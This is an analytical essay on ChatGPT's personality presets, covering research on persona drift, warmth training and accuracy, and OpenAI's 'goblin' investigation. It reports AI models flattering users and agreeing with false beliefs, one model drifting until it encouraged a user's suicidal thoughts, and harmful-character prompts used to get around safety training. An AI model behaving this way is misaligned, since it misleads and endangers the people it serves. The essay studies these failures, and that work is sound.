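OpenAI added the four characteristic settings on 19 December 2025, and two outlets recommended them for opposite complaints. Engadget suggested them to anyone who found ChatGPT "rude or sassy". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* told readers who found it "a little, well, sycophantic" that they could now change that.

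TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, based on a weekend of trying the settings, reported that they immediately changed ChatGPT's tone and could make it sound like a human resources department or an overly dramatic friend.

These settings may not reduce sycophancy. OpenAI illustrates the warmth setting with a request for job interview tips. With More selected, the answer opens with "You've got this", while with Less it goes straight to company research and practised answers. OpenAI describes the second version as equally long and complete but more emotionally neutral. A user who turns warmth down can expect fewer compliments, but OpenAI does not say in this example that ChatGPT will be quicker to point out a bad plan.

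The new controls also made the product harder to test. Four settings with three positions each give 81 combinations, or 648 across the eight base styles, not counting custom instructions or saved memories. OpenAI had said in August that its four original presets passed its sycophancy tests, but its release note for the characteristic settings includes no such result. An automated test could probably cover all 648 combinations, but not everything users might write in their own instructions.

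During 2026, OpenAI worked much more on the default personality than on the menu. It changed the standard model's tone or style at least six times between January and June, according to its release notes. In January, it changed the system prompt to help GPT-5.2 Instant adapt its tone to the context, which is close to the single assistant Simo had said people wanted. In February the company aimed for a more measured tone, and in March for fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe".

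The range of personalities shrank over the same months. In February, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which some people had kept using because they liked its manner. In March it dropped the Nerdy preset and moved its users to the default, but in July it gave paying users more room to write their own instructions.

The release notes list no further changes to the presets through the end of October. On 8 December, InternetUA's *ChatGPT можна налаштувати під себе* (2026), a Ukrainian guide to customizing ChatGPT, still listed the default, the six presets that remained after Nerdy was removed, and the four characteristic settings.

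### A repair or a product feature

OpenAI's stated reasons for presets changed more in emphasis than in substance. In the rollback post, OpenAI first argued that one default cannot suit everybody, and Simo repeated the argument in November. At the August launch, OpenAI said the presets had met its standard on sycophancy but did not suggest that they would reduce it.

OpenAI put more emphasis on enjoyment with GPT-5.1. According to Inside Telecom's *GPT-5.1 Hits the Market with Adjustable Personality Traits*, OpenAI said users had told it that AI should "not only be smart, but also enjoyable to talk to". On its help page, the company tells people to choose the style that feels "most useful or enjoyable".

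These documents support describing presets as a product feature that OpenAI first promised while it was fixing its model. The opening of the April post listed personalization among the fixes, so readers had some reason to take it for a remedy. After that, OpenAI consistently dealt with sycophancy through training, testing and launch decisions. When users complained about a cold default, it changed the default. The company deserves credit for correcting the fault in the model and for not telling users that they could avoid flattery by choosing the right personality, a claim that Çıtak and Tom's Guide came closer to making.

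Presets could still have contributed to safety in a more modest way, by limiting how many people a mistake reaches. OpenAI said it had based the November options on how people "naturally steer the model", so it was again learning from what users seemed to like, as it had with the thumbs-up signal in April. But a mistake in Quirky should reach only the people who selected it, rather than everyone who has not changed the default, as long as the behaviour stays inside the preset.

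## How a preset changes what the model writes

Whether a fault in the Quirky preset can spread beyond it depends on how presets work. In ChatGPT, a preset is largely a system prompt. In April 2026, OpenAI published part of Nerdy's prompt, which opens by describing the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". Selecting Nerdy added these instructions to the text that the shared model was already receiving, rather than loading a separate model.

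### The layers of instruction and their order

Every instruction acts through the trained model, so post-training affects how well each one works. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority, and the model should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. Root rules, which mostly prohibit serious harms, always apply. System instructions, which only OpenAI can give, rank next, followed by instructions from developers who build on its models, then those from users. Guidelines rank lowest and are defaults that even an unstated preference can override. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one applies.

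OpenAI's help pages describe how the personal settings fit in:

| Layer | Who controls it | What happens in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | OpenAI | Has no rank, but affects how every instruction works |
| Developer's rules | OpenAI | Root and system rules override anything the user writes; many defaults can give way |
| Preset's system prompt | OpenAI writes it, the user selects it | Gives way to safety rules, the needs of the task, conflicting memories and instructions in the chat |
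| Characteristic settings | The user, from three positions | Work alongside the preset, with no stated order |
| Custom instructions | The user | Work alongside the preset, with no stated order |
| Saved memories | ChatGPT, from the user's chats | May override or weaken the preset's visible traits |
| Current message | The user | Can adjust or obscure the preset, and replaces the user's earlier conflicting requests |

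OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT "will try to follow" a characteristic setting such as warmth, so a user who selects the Efficient preset and sets warmth to More has to try the combination to find out what it does.

The preset's place in this order seems to contradict the Model Spec, in which a system message outranks a user's message. A possible explanation is that a higher-ranking instruction can leave the choice of tone to the user. In OpenAI's guide for developers who write their own personality prompts, the sample Professional prompt asks for business language "unless explicitly directed otherwise by the user", and the sample Efficient prompt rules out conversational language "unless initiated by the user". ChatGPT's own prompts may be worded differently, but the help pages describe the same result.

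Under OpenAI's rules, a preset may make an answer warmer but not less truthful. If a user asks for a realistic pirate, the model may infer that swearing is acceptable. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks. In the Model Spec, OpenAI also commits to not letting customization in ChatGPT override anything above the guideline level.

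The rules describe intended behavior, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and a model may apply what it learned in unintended ways.

### One request under two presets

Suppose a user asks for quick advice before a big presentation. The user has no custom instructions or saved memories and hasn't changed the characteristic settings. No safety rule applies, and the user asks for brevity but doesn't specify a tone, so the preset can have a large effect on the answer.

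In OpenAI's sample for Efficient, ChatGPT recommends choosing one core message and repeating it in the opening, body and closing, so the audience is more likely to remember it. In the Friendly sample, it recommends two slow breaths and eye contact with someone friendly, which will make the talk feel "more like a conversation than a performance".

OpenAI intends the tone to differ, but the advice differs too. Efficient addresses the structure of the talk, while Friendly addresses the speaker's nerves. Both suggestions are sensible, but Efficient's would be more useful to someone with a muddled talk and Friendly's to someone who is frightened. The advice plausibly differs because a model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece affects what follows. A warm opening makes a sentence about feelings more likely, and that sentence may then lead to advice about nerves.

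A single pair of answers can't show that a preset changes the model's advice, because the advice can also vary between answers under the same preset. A factual question leaves less room for variation. When the user asks whether ants farm fungi, the model answers yes in both samples and describes ants that gather plant material to grow their food. The Friendly answer adds a joke about marriage.

If the user instead asked for an email postponing the presentation, the preset should barely show, because OpenAI does not intend presets to affect drafts.

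### What the style claim predicts

OpenAI's claim is that changing the personality does not alter what ChatGPT "can or cannot do" or its safety rules, and that it "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". If this is true, several things should follow when testers give the same model the same prompts under different presets:

- The share of correct answers to questions with known answers should be the same, apart from chance variation.
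- ChatGPT should refuse harmful requests equally often, and answer harmless ones equally often.
- Requested code should work equally well, and drafts should not take on the preset's manner unless the user wants it.

The word "can" in the claim is open to interpretation. A model may be able to solve a problem under every preset but make more mistakes when its instructions call for a very short answer. OpenAI could say the ability is intact, but the user still gets a wrong answer. A useful test therefore measures how often the model succeeds, repeating each problem enough times to separate the preset's effect from ordinary variation.

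The claim also doesn't specifically address sycophancy. A preset could leave every ability and safety rule in place and still make ChatGPT agree more readily with a user's mistake. That would violate the Model Spec's commitment to truthfulness but fit a loose reading of "how ChatGPT communicates", so sycophancy needs a separate test.

OpenAI's guide for developers makes it harder to separate style from substance. In it, OpenAI says personality prompts help control "decision-making style" and calls personality an "operational lever" that improves consistency and reduces drift. The sample Fact-Based prompt forbids the model to agree with claims that conflict with evidence, and OpenAI says this personality "clamps hallucinations", meaning it limits invented facts. The one-line descriptions of Fact-Based and of ChatGPT's Candid preset both begin "Direct and encouraging".

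If such a prompt reduces invented facts, a personality can affect accuracy. The help page's claim could still be true of ChatGPT if OpenAI keeps such instructions out of the presets or applies them equally to every preset. The guide advises developers to limit personalities to how a system responds and to test them, which is sound advice because its own samples easily go further.

### Trait directions inside a model

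Research on models' internal workings offers some support for separating style from knowledge. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as humour or sycophancy. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the method. Researchers write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for the trait and the other discouraging it. They ask the same 20 questions under every prompt, which gives 200 answers. They then average the activations for each side and subtract:

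*persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it*

Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers use system prompts to find these vectors, so a preset's prompt probably moves the activations in similar ways.

The traits are in the shared model before anyone writes a preset. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four of them in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from throughout its training. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the first stage of training, although humour took much longer. The early directions still worked on the finished assistant. Post-training weakened the sycophantic direction's effect but did not create or erase the direction. Similarly, a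 preset can probably make flattery more or less likely, but the model keeps the capacity for it.

Izawa and colleagues traced persona control in two small models to just three attention heads in each. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier text to the word the model is working on. The researchers found that these heads mainly changed style and had little effect on facts or on following instructions. This is encouraging for OpenAI's claim because it suggests that a developer could change a model's style without changing much else.

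But the same few heads contributed strongly to all six personas in the study, which included a humorous one, a sycophantic one and one that made up information. A change intended only to make a model more playful might therefore affect how readily it agrees with users. The study does not show that this happens with an ordinary personality prompt, but it gives a reason to test for it.

Izawa and colleagues also found that a common kind of test can miss incoherent writing. When they pushed traits too far, the models wrote incoherently, but their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for any persona except the one that made things up. Equal knowledge scores across presets would be some evidence, but not proof, that the replies were equally good.

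### Why a prompt may not hold

A preset's influence can fade during a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews a likely cause. A model weighs all the text it has received when it writes each word, and the system prompt becomes a smaller share of that text as the chat grows. Researchers suspect its instructions then count for less.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured this fading in seven models. They used system prompts to assign fictional characters, including the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000, and ran conversations of more than 100 exchanges. They gave the models the same test questions after ten different lengths of conversation, from none to the full dialogue.

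The models stayed in character less well as the conversations got longer. The decline was greater when users wanted recipes or travel plans than when they interviewed the character about itself. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire also moved closer to those they gave with no character assigned. The conversations fit well within the amount of text the models could process, so the change was not caused by the instructions being cut off.

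The characters also affected performance and safety. At the start, models with an assigned character followed general instructions less well than the same models without one. They also complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. Asking for brevity is a much smaller change than assigning a villain or a vampire, and OpenAI trains its models to handle its presets, so ChatGPT may show no such effect. Very few users would see the full fading either, because the test conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats.

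In these experiments, models drifted back towards their default persona. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from it in emotional and philosophical conversations, as Sydney had. The direction of drift matters for safety. When a Cynical preset fades, the user gets a blander assistant, which is mostly a nuisance. But in one simulated conversation that Lu and colleagues examined, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its default persona and eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

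Lu and colleagues gave the models no system prompt in their main drift experiment, so it does not show whether a preset would have helped. Their map of personas suggests that the effect would depend on the preset. Calm and methodical traits were close to the default Assistant in one model, while sarcastic, irreverent and flippant traits were among the furthest from it in another. A Professional prompt might therefore keep a model near its default, and a Cynical prompt might start it some distance away. This prediction is based on models from companies other than OpenAI. Running a long emotional conversation under each ChatGPT preset would test it.

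The researchers' own remedy changed the activations directly. Whenever a model's position on the line between the Assistant and other characters fell below a set floor, they moved it back up to the floor. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful character to get around a model's safety training, and it caused no overall loss on four tests of ability. A developer could in principle apply the same floor to every preset, but a floor high enough to prevent dangerous drift might also make Cynical and Quirky sound much like the default.

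One advantage of a preset over a tone requested in the chat is that it is less likely to be lost as the conversation continues. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) calls system-level placement "a particularly robust anchor" for a persona, but notes that some AI agents have lost this anchor when a session resumed. ChatGPT applies a newly selected preset to existing chats, which suggests that it supplies the preset's prompt again as the conversation continues. A tone requested early in a very long chat may disappear altogether, because ChatGPT shortens such chats to fit the model's limits and prioritizes the newest and most relevant parts.

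### Prompted and trained personas

A developer can also train a persona into the model. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with prompting and with steering by persona vectors, using three small open models and 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and sycophantic ones.

For each persona, researchers wrote about ten first-person statements of character. A larger model answered prompts in that character, and the researchers trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote reflections on its new character and conversations with itself, which the researchers used for further training.

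To test how firmly each persona held, the researchers told the models to drop any role-play and respond as their real selves. Prompted personas often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Steered personas held up well in two models but poorly in the third, and trained personas were the most robust on average.

Another of their tests resembles a user changing presets during a chat. The original model wrote the first answer in its usual manner, and the trained model wrote the second after the user said "Tell me more". An automated classifier could usually recognise the trained persona in the second answer, with scores between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1. With only the first stage of training, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84, because the models more often returned to the earlier manner. Earlier replies can evidently weaken a new persona, and more thorough training reduces this effect.

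*Point of Order* (2025) found a similar benefit in simulated civic meetings. Personas with extra training changed less, and more predictably, between the early and late parts of a meeting than personas that relied on prompts alone.

Trained personas also need checks for accuracy. Maiya and colleagues concluded that character training had little or no effect on general ability, except with a deliberately malicious persona. Most of their results support this, but the loving persona lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 54.7% to 47.4%. The same model's score on a test of commonsense reasoning rose from 59.5% to 70.0%. The other two models showed no comparable fall on TruthfulQA with that persona. A gentle character can affect accuracy in one model but not another, which is another reason to retest presets after each update.

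OpenAI's presets combine prompting with training. The company trains its models to follow personality prompts, and it designed a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. This should make the model keep to a persona more consistently than it would with a prompt alone. But all users share the trained model, so a habit rewarded under one preset can appear under others. A developer who relies only on prompts avoids that risk, but the model is more likely to drop the persona.

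### The kinds of instability within a preset's reach

A preset works best when the problem is that the default persona doesn't suit a user's taste. It might also reduce drift if ChatGPT keeps supplying the preset's prompt and that prompt describes a manner close to the default. The prompt could at least reinforce that manner after the conversation has moved to a difficult subject.

A preset can't control version shift, which happens in the underlying model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The company replaced the model behind everyday chats again on 6 August, according to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). A user could keep the same preset in the same conversation and get answers from a different model. The prompt may preserve some of the tone, but it can't make the new model keep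 the old one's judgement.

A model's name does not always identify the version in use. After the August update, ordinary chats used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's coding tool Codex still used the July version under the same name. Paid users can also move to a smaller model when they reach a usage limit, without changing their personality settings.

A preset cannot remove a fault from the shared model, though its prompt may partly hide one. A preset like Candid might have offset some of GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but only for people who had selected it.

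## Controlled tests of whether tone changes accuracy and agreement

OpenAI maintains that a personality only guides how ChatGPT communicates. If so, a friendly model should get as many answers right as a neutral one. Researchers have tested this on other models by changing the tone and checking the answers, and they found that changing the tone tends to change accuracy too. The effect is smaller and much less regular when the tone comes from a system prompt, as it largely does in a ChatGPT preset.

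### Five models retrained to sound warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026) reports the most detailed experiment. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation, without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama.

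To check that the training had worked, the researchers measured how much better each model's text fitted after phrases like "My friend said" than after ones like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

The researchers then asked each model's original and warm versions the same questions, drawn from four collections covering general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exams. They reworded the medical questions to sound like someone asking about a relative. The models answered in their own words, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of the grades against human judgements.

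The warm models' error rates rose in every collection, by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, the researchers estimated an average rise of 7.43 points. With that increase, a model that previously got 10 questions in 100 wrong would get about 17 wrong.

The researchers also added sentences to the questions to express an emotion, describe the user's relationship with the model, or explain how much depended on the answer. In other versions, the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

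| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. In the article's example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model's reply gently corrects them, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees.

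Warmth training seems to have made the models less accurate in general and also more inclined to agree with users. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. About two-thirds of that gap remained when the user stated no belief.

### The average and the headline range

The article's abstract says that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher than the original models. That range is hard to reconcile with an average increase of 7.43 points, especially since none of the four collections showed an average increase as large as 10 points. The article does not explain how the researchers arrived at the range.

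The reported averages exceed 10 points only when the user is sad or states a wrong belief, and none is close to 30. The range of 10 to 30 points therefore most likely describes the particular combinations of model, task and message in which accuracy fell most. A fairer figure is 7.43 points for a plain factual question and about 12 when the user is sad or mistaken.

The first version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), and the version published in Nature report the same average but make different comparisons for sadness. In the first version, the gap nearly doubled, from 6.8 points to 11.9. The published version uses the adjusted average of 7.43 as its baseline, which makes the increase 60%.

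### Whether warmth was the cause

Retraining in any style can harm a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on a cold version of the same conversations, with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models were significantly more accurate than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested.

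This is good evidence that the warm style mattered, but the researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth. Cold replies are also more direct, and directness might help a model answer correctly. The researchers did rule out length as the main explanation. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors to 6.99 points.

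Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the Nature study needed a neutral control, meaning a model retrained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They ran that test on three models, including the study's smaller Llama, using nearly 16,000 conversations from the same source. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the misconceptions test fell from 74% to 65% with either unchanged or warm replies. A DeepSeek model's score on maths problems fell from 82% to 55% with unchanged replies and to 59% with warm ones.

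Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage comes from the training material. Training on long, rambling chats makes a model worse at the short factual questions in the tests because the chats are unlike those questions.

The result from Shi and colleagues shows that retraining alone can cause losses as large as those in the Nature study, but it doesn't show that retraining alone caused the losses there. The cold models in the Nature study learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and mostly did as well as the original models or better. The warm models also kept their maths scores, which suggests that their retraining did less general harm than the retraining by Shi and colleagues.

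A second experiment by Shi and colleagues is also consistent with warmth having some effect. They trained the models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the subjects of the tests, and most of the general losses disappeared. But when every example was warm, all three models did worse on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%. When the tone varied by subject, with warmth used only for emotional support, Llama scored 42%, and the other two models also did better than their warm versions. The evidence is only suggestive, because this experiment had no neutral version, and in the larger experiment the warm models did better on this test than the neutral ones.

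Which explanation is right matters a great deal for presets. A preset that works through a system prompt should avoid the problem if retraining is the cause, but it may not if warmth is the cause.

### Warmth from a system prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested warmth instructions in a system prompt, without retraining the models (Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o). This was the part of the study closest to a commercial preset. Accuracy again fell in many cases, but the drops were smaller than after retraining and less consistent across models and tasks.

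The warm prompt's effect was weaker on average, but it still lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and up to 12 in Llama-70b when the user stated a wrong belief.

Shi and colleagues wrote eight prompts and tested them on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B with 11 sets of questions. Their baseline prompt, which is rather like ChatGPT's Efficient preset, asked for direct answers without emotional language. Other prompts added warmth in steps, up to one that put emotional connection first. Another copied the warmth instructions from the Nature study.

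GPT-4o-mini's maths score fell with each step towards warmth, from 91.5% to 84.6% overall. The Nature study's instructions lowered its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same instructions raised Llama's maths score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt led it to reason more carefully, but they halved its medical reasoning score, from 43.4% to 21.7%.

These results show that a prompt about tone can move accuracy by more than 10 points. The direction depends on the model and the subject, so the results don't support a general rule that a warm prompt makes a model less accurate. A developer can't infer from good results in maths that a preset is safe for medical questions.

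Careful wording can avoid much of the loss of accuracy. One of the eight prompts asked for warmth about emotional matters and directness about facts. With it, GPT-4o-mini stayed within about one point of its baseline in maths and got its best trivia score. According to Simo, OpenAI's user research found that most people want an assistant that adapts its tone in roughly this way. A Friendly preset written along these lines might lose very little accuracy.

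Sycophancy was harder to reduce. Shi and colleagues gave the models 900 questions designed to elicit agreement with the user. Even with the most successful prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89.0% of the time and Llama 77.2%. One of the prompts explicitly told the models not to be sycophantic. The questions were meant to be difficult, so these rates don't represent ordinary chats. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a preset such as Candid could make a model that has learned to flatter give honest advice.

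### Descriptions of personality beyond warmth

Presets vary other qualities besides warmth. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They wrote system prompts that used a string of adjectives to give a model a high, medium or low level of one trait. The low-conscientiousness prompt, for example, included "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless". They tried the prompts on five models, including GPT-4.1, and measured general knowledge, truthfulness, moral judgement, knowledge useful for making weapons, and how often a model abandoned an answer when challenged.

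Low conscientiousness had the largest effect. The models lost 20 to 40 points on the tests the researchers classed as safety tests, and did substantially worse on general knowledge. This result is weak evidence about presets, because a model told to act like an extremely careless person is following instructions when it answers carelessly, and no company offers such a personality.

The result for extraversion is more relevant, because several presets are meant to be chatty or playful. A highly extraverted prompt lowered scores on the misconceptions test by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in a Llama 3 model, with little change in general knowledge scores. A prompt that asked for a medium level of every trait raised GPT-4.1's score on the misconceptions test by 3.9 points. A bland personality may make a model slightly more accurate than a lively one does, although the prompts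 described the traits in far stronger terms than a commercial preset would.

The study has other limits. It used only one prompt wording, and Fitz and colleagues warn that small wording changes can cause large swings in performance. They mostly varied one trait at a time, whereas a preset combines several. Human personality traits may also be a poor way to describe a language model. They also use the word "safety" broadly. A lower score for knowledge about weapons might even make a model safer, and none of the tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests.

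Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) focused on agreeableness in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open models play them. Each character responded to 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The link was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.87.

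That fits the worry about friendly presets, but in most of the models, playing a character reduced agreement compared with having no character. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 out of 1 for agreement without a character and averaged 0.05 with one. More than 99% of its characters agreed less than the plain assistant, so the reduction wasn't limited to the critics. Shah and colleagues suggest that a definite character helps a model keep its position when a user presses it.

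This is the best evidence here that a preset might improve on the default, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers scored agreement with opinions, many about ethics, politics or personal choices, and counted disagreement as the better response. A character that always disagreed would therefore score perfectly without being more accurate. The results also varied between models. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model in the study and the only one from OpenAI, characters on average agreed about as often as the plain assistant, and the more agreeable ones agreed less.

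### Unchanged refusals and more wrong answers

Ibrahim and colleagues ran tests that correspond to both parts of OpenAI's claim, about abilities and about safety rules. Their warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and maths, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who had run just these tests would have concluded that the retraining had changed only the tone.

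Refusal tests count how often a model declines requests for harmful material, so they can't detect ordinary mistakes. If someone asks which illness might explain a brother's symptoms, the model should answer, and a refusal test doesn't measure whether the answer is right. On 1,000 medical questions like those in the Nature study, the warm models would give about 86 more wrong answers than the originals, but they would refuse harmful requests just as often. OpenAI's statement about safety rules could therefore be true of a preset that left its users worse informed.

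The knowledge test may have missed the problem because it is multiple-choice, which leaves a model little room to comfort the user or soften a correction. In the main tests, the models wrote free text, with a setting that allowed more random variation in word choice. Ibrahim and colleagues think that warmth training changed how the models weighed accuracy against other aims in open conversation, but they don't know which features of a question trigger this change.

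Fitz and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a more extreme personality. A prompt combining low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered GPT-4.1's score on one test of moral judgement by 26.4 points, but lowered its general knowledge score by less than 3.

Refusals may not hold either. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found this with fictional characters, so a developer needs to test refusals separately from accuracy.

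OpenAI went beyond testing refusals in August 2025, when it said that its first four presets had met its standard on sycophancy. This was a good test to add, but it would not catch all the errors in the Nature study, many of which occurred when the user had expressed no opinion for the model to agree with. To catch those, OpenAI would need to compare each preset with the default on plain factual questions, then repeat the questions with users who express sadness or state a false belief.

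### How far the results apply to ChatGPT

A search found no published tests of ChatGPT's own presets. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, objective and sycophantic personas through system prompts, but the researchers wrote those prompts. Any conclusions about the Friendly or Quirky presets are therefore inferences from other models with other instructions.

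The effects are probably smaller in ChatGPT. The Nature study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since trained its models specifically to avoid sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that companies may use more sophisticated training than theirs, and that few real messages may combine a factual question with a personal disclosure and an emotion. Their warmth instructions also applied to every answer, whereas OpenAI wants the needs of the task to take priority over its presets.

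Other differences could make the risk larger. The researchers trained their models on ordinary conversations rather than intimate ones, and mostly tested questions with clear answers. People also ask friendly assistants about relationships and career plans, where a wrong answer is harder to recognise. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models also sided with users too readily when asked for personal advice. Their main tests used single questions, so they don't show what happens when a user repeats a mistaken belief over a long conversation.

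The article cites OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o as a sign that products already face this trade-off. The episode is weak evidence about warmth in particular, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

The results from retraining may apply more directly to ChatGPT's default personality than to the presets. If OpenAI used training to produce the warmer defaults of August and November 2025, those changes resemble the retraining in the Nature study, which caused the larger and more consistent losses. The new defaults also applied to everyone who had never chosen a preset. OpenAI reported that the August change did not increase sycophancy, but it gave no figures for accuracy.

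Selecting Efficient might help a user avoid the risk, since the cold models in the Nature study were generally at least as accurate as the originals. But the researchers made those models by retraining and did not test a cold system prompt, so it is unclear whether a preset would have the same benefit.

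## ChatGPT's Nerdy preset as a case from deployment

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality is the best-documented case of a preset causing trouble in a released product. Its training helped make the assistant mention goblins too often. OpenAI published its investigation on 29 April 2026, with figures from ChatGPT's traffic and the company's training runs. The fault was trivial, but it also affected users who had never selected the preset.

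### From a verbal habit to a suspect preset

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's answers for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, often for a small hidden problem. OpenAI did not consider the increases especially alarming at the time.

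The complaints grew after GPT-5.4 arrived on 5 March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, posted on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the user pants2 reported seeing the word "goblin" in almost every conversation, including three times in four messages. In one of those messages, ChatGPT warned that something "turns into legal goblins fast".

OpenAI investigated again and found that the creatures were especially common in answers to people who had selected Nerdy. The preset's prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which explained some of the style. The published part of the prompt doesn't mention goblins.

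It is less clear when the habit began. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, which would put them before the first presets launched in August 2025. OpenAI also acknowledges that the habit may predate GPT-5.1. Training for Nerdy therefore probably amplified an existing tendency.

### How concentrated the goblins were

Nerdy produced a small share of ChatGPT's responses but most of its goblins:

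| | Nerdy | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Share of "goblin" mentions | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Mentions compared with an even spread | 26.7 times as many | 0.34 times as many |

Dividing the two figures in the last row shows that the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response without Nerdy.

Some of that difference may come from the users, since people who choose a personality called Nerdy may well ask about fantasy games more often than others do. The figures also don't show how often users saw the word "goblin", because the ratio could be the same whether the word was common or rare.

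A third of the mentions reached people who weren't using Nerdy, but not all of those were leakage, since people also ask ChatGPT about folklore and games. The change over time under each preset is better evidence of leakage. OpenAI charted this change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and Jeremy Laird reported the results in PC Gamer. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. Laird also gives a rise of 64% for the default personality, but readings of the chart differ on that figure, so the evidence of leakage is firmer for Quirky and Friendly.

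The habit increased most in presets with a playful or chatty manner, which suggests that it spread along with that manner. This is a modest point in favour of presets, because people who had chosen Efficient or Professional seem to have avoided most of the problem.

Having separate presets also helped OpenAI find the cause. The company reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT, so the cluster of goblin mentions under Nerdy led it to look at that preset's training. If OpenAI had rewarded the same playfulness in a single default persona, no such cluster would have appeared.

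### The reward signal and the test without the prompt

The investigators next looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals. They used the coding tool Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

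The audit compared answers to the same task, so differences in what Nerdy users ask about can't explain the result. The percentage shows how many datasets had the preference, but not how strong it was. A signal with no preference would probably favour the creature answers in about half the datasets. The signal may have been rewarding livelier writing that happened to contain more goblins. Even then, training could have made goblins more common, because it reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers have in common.

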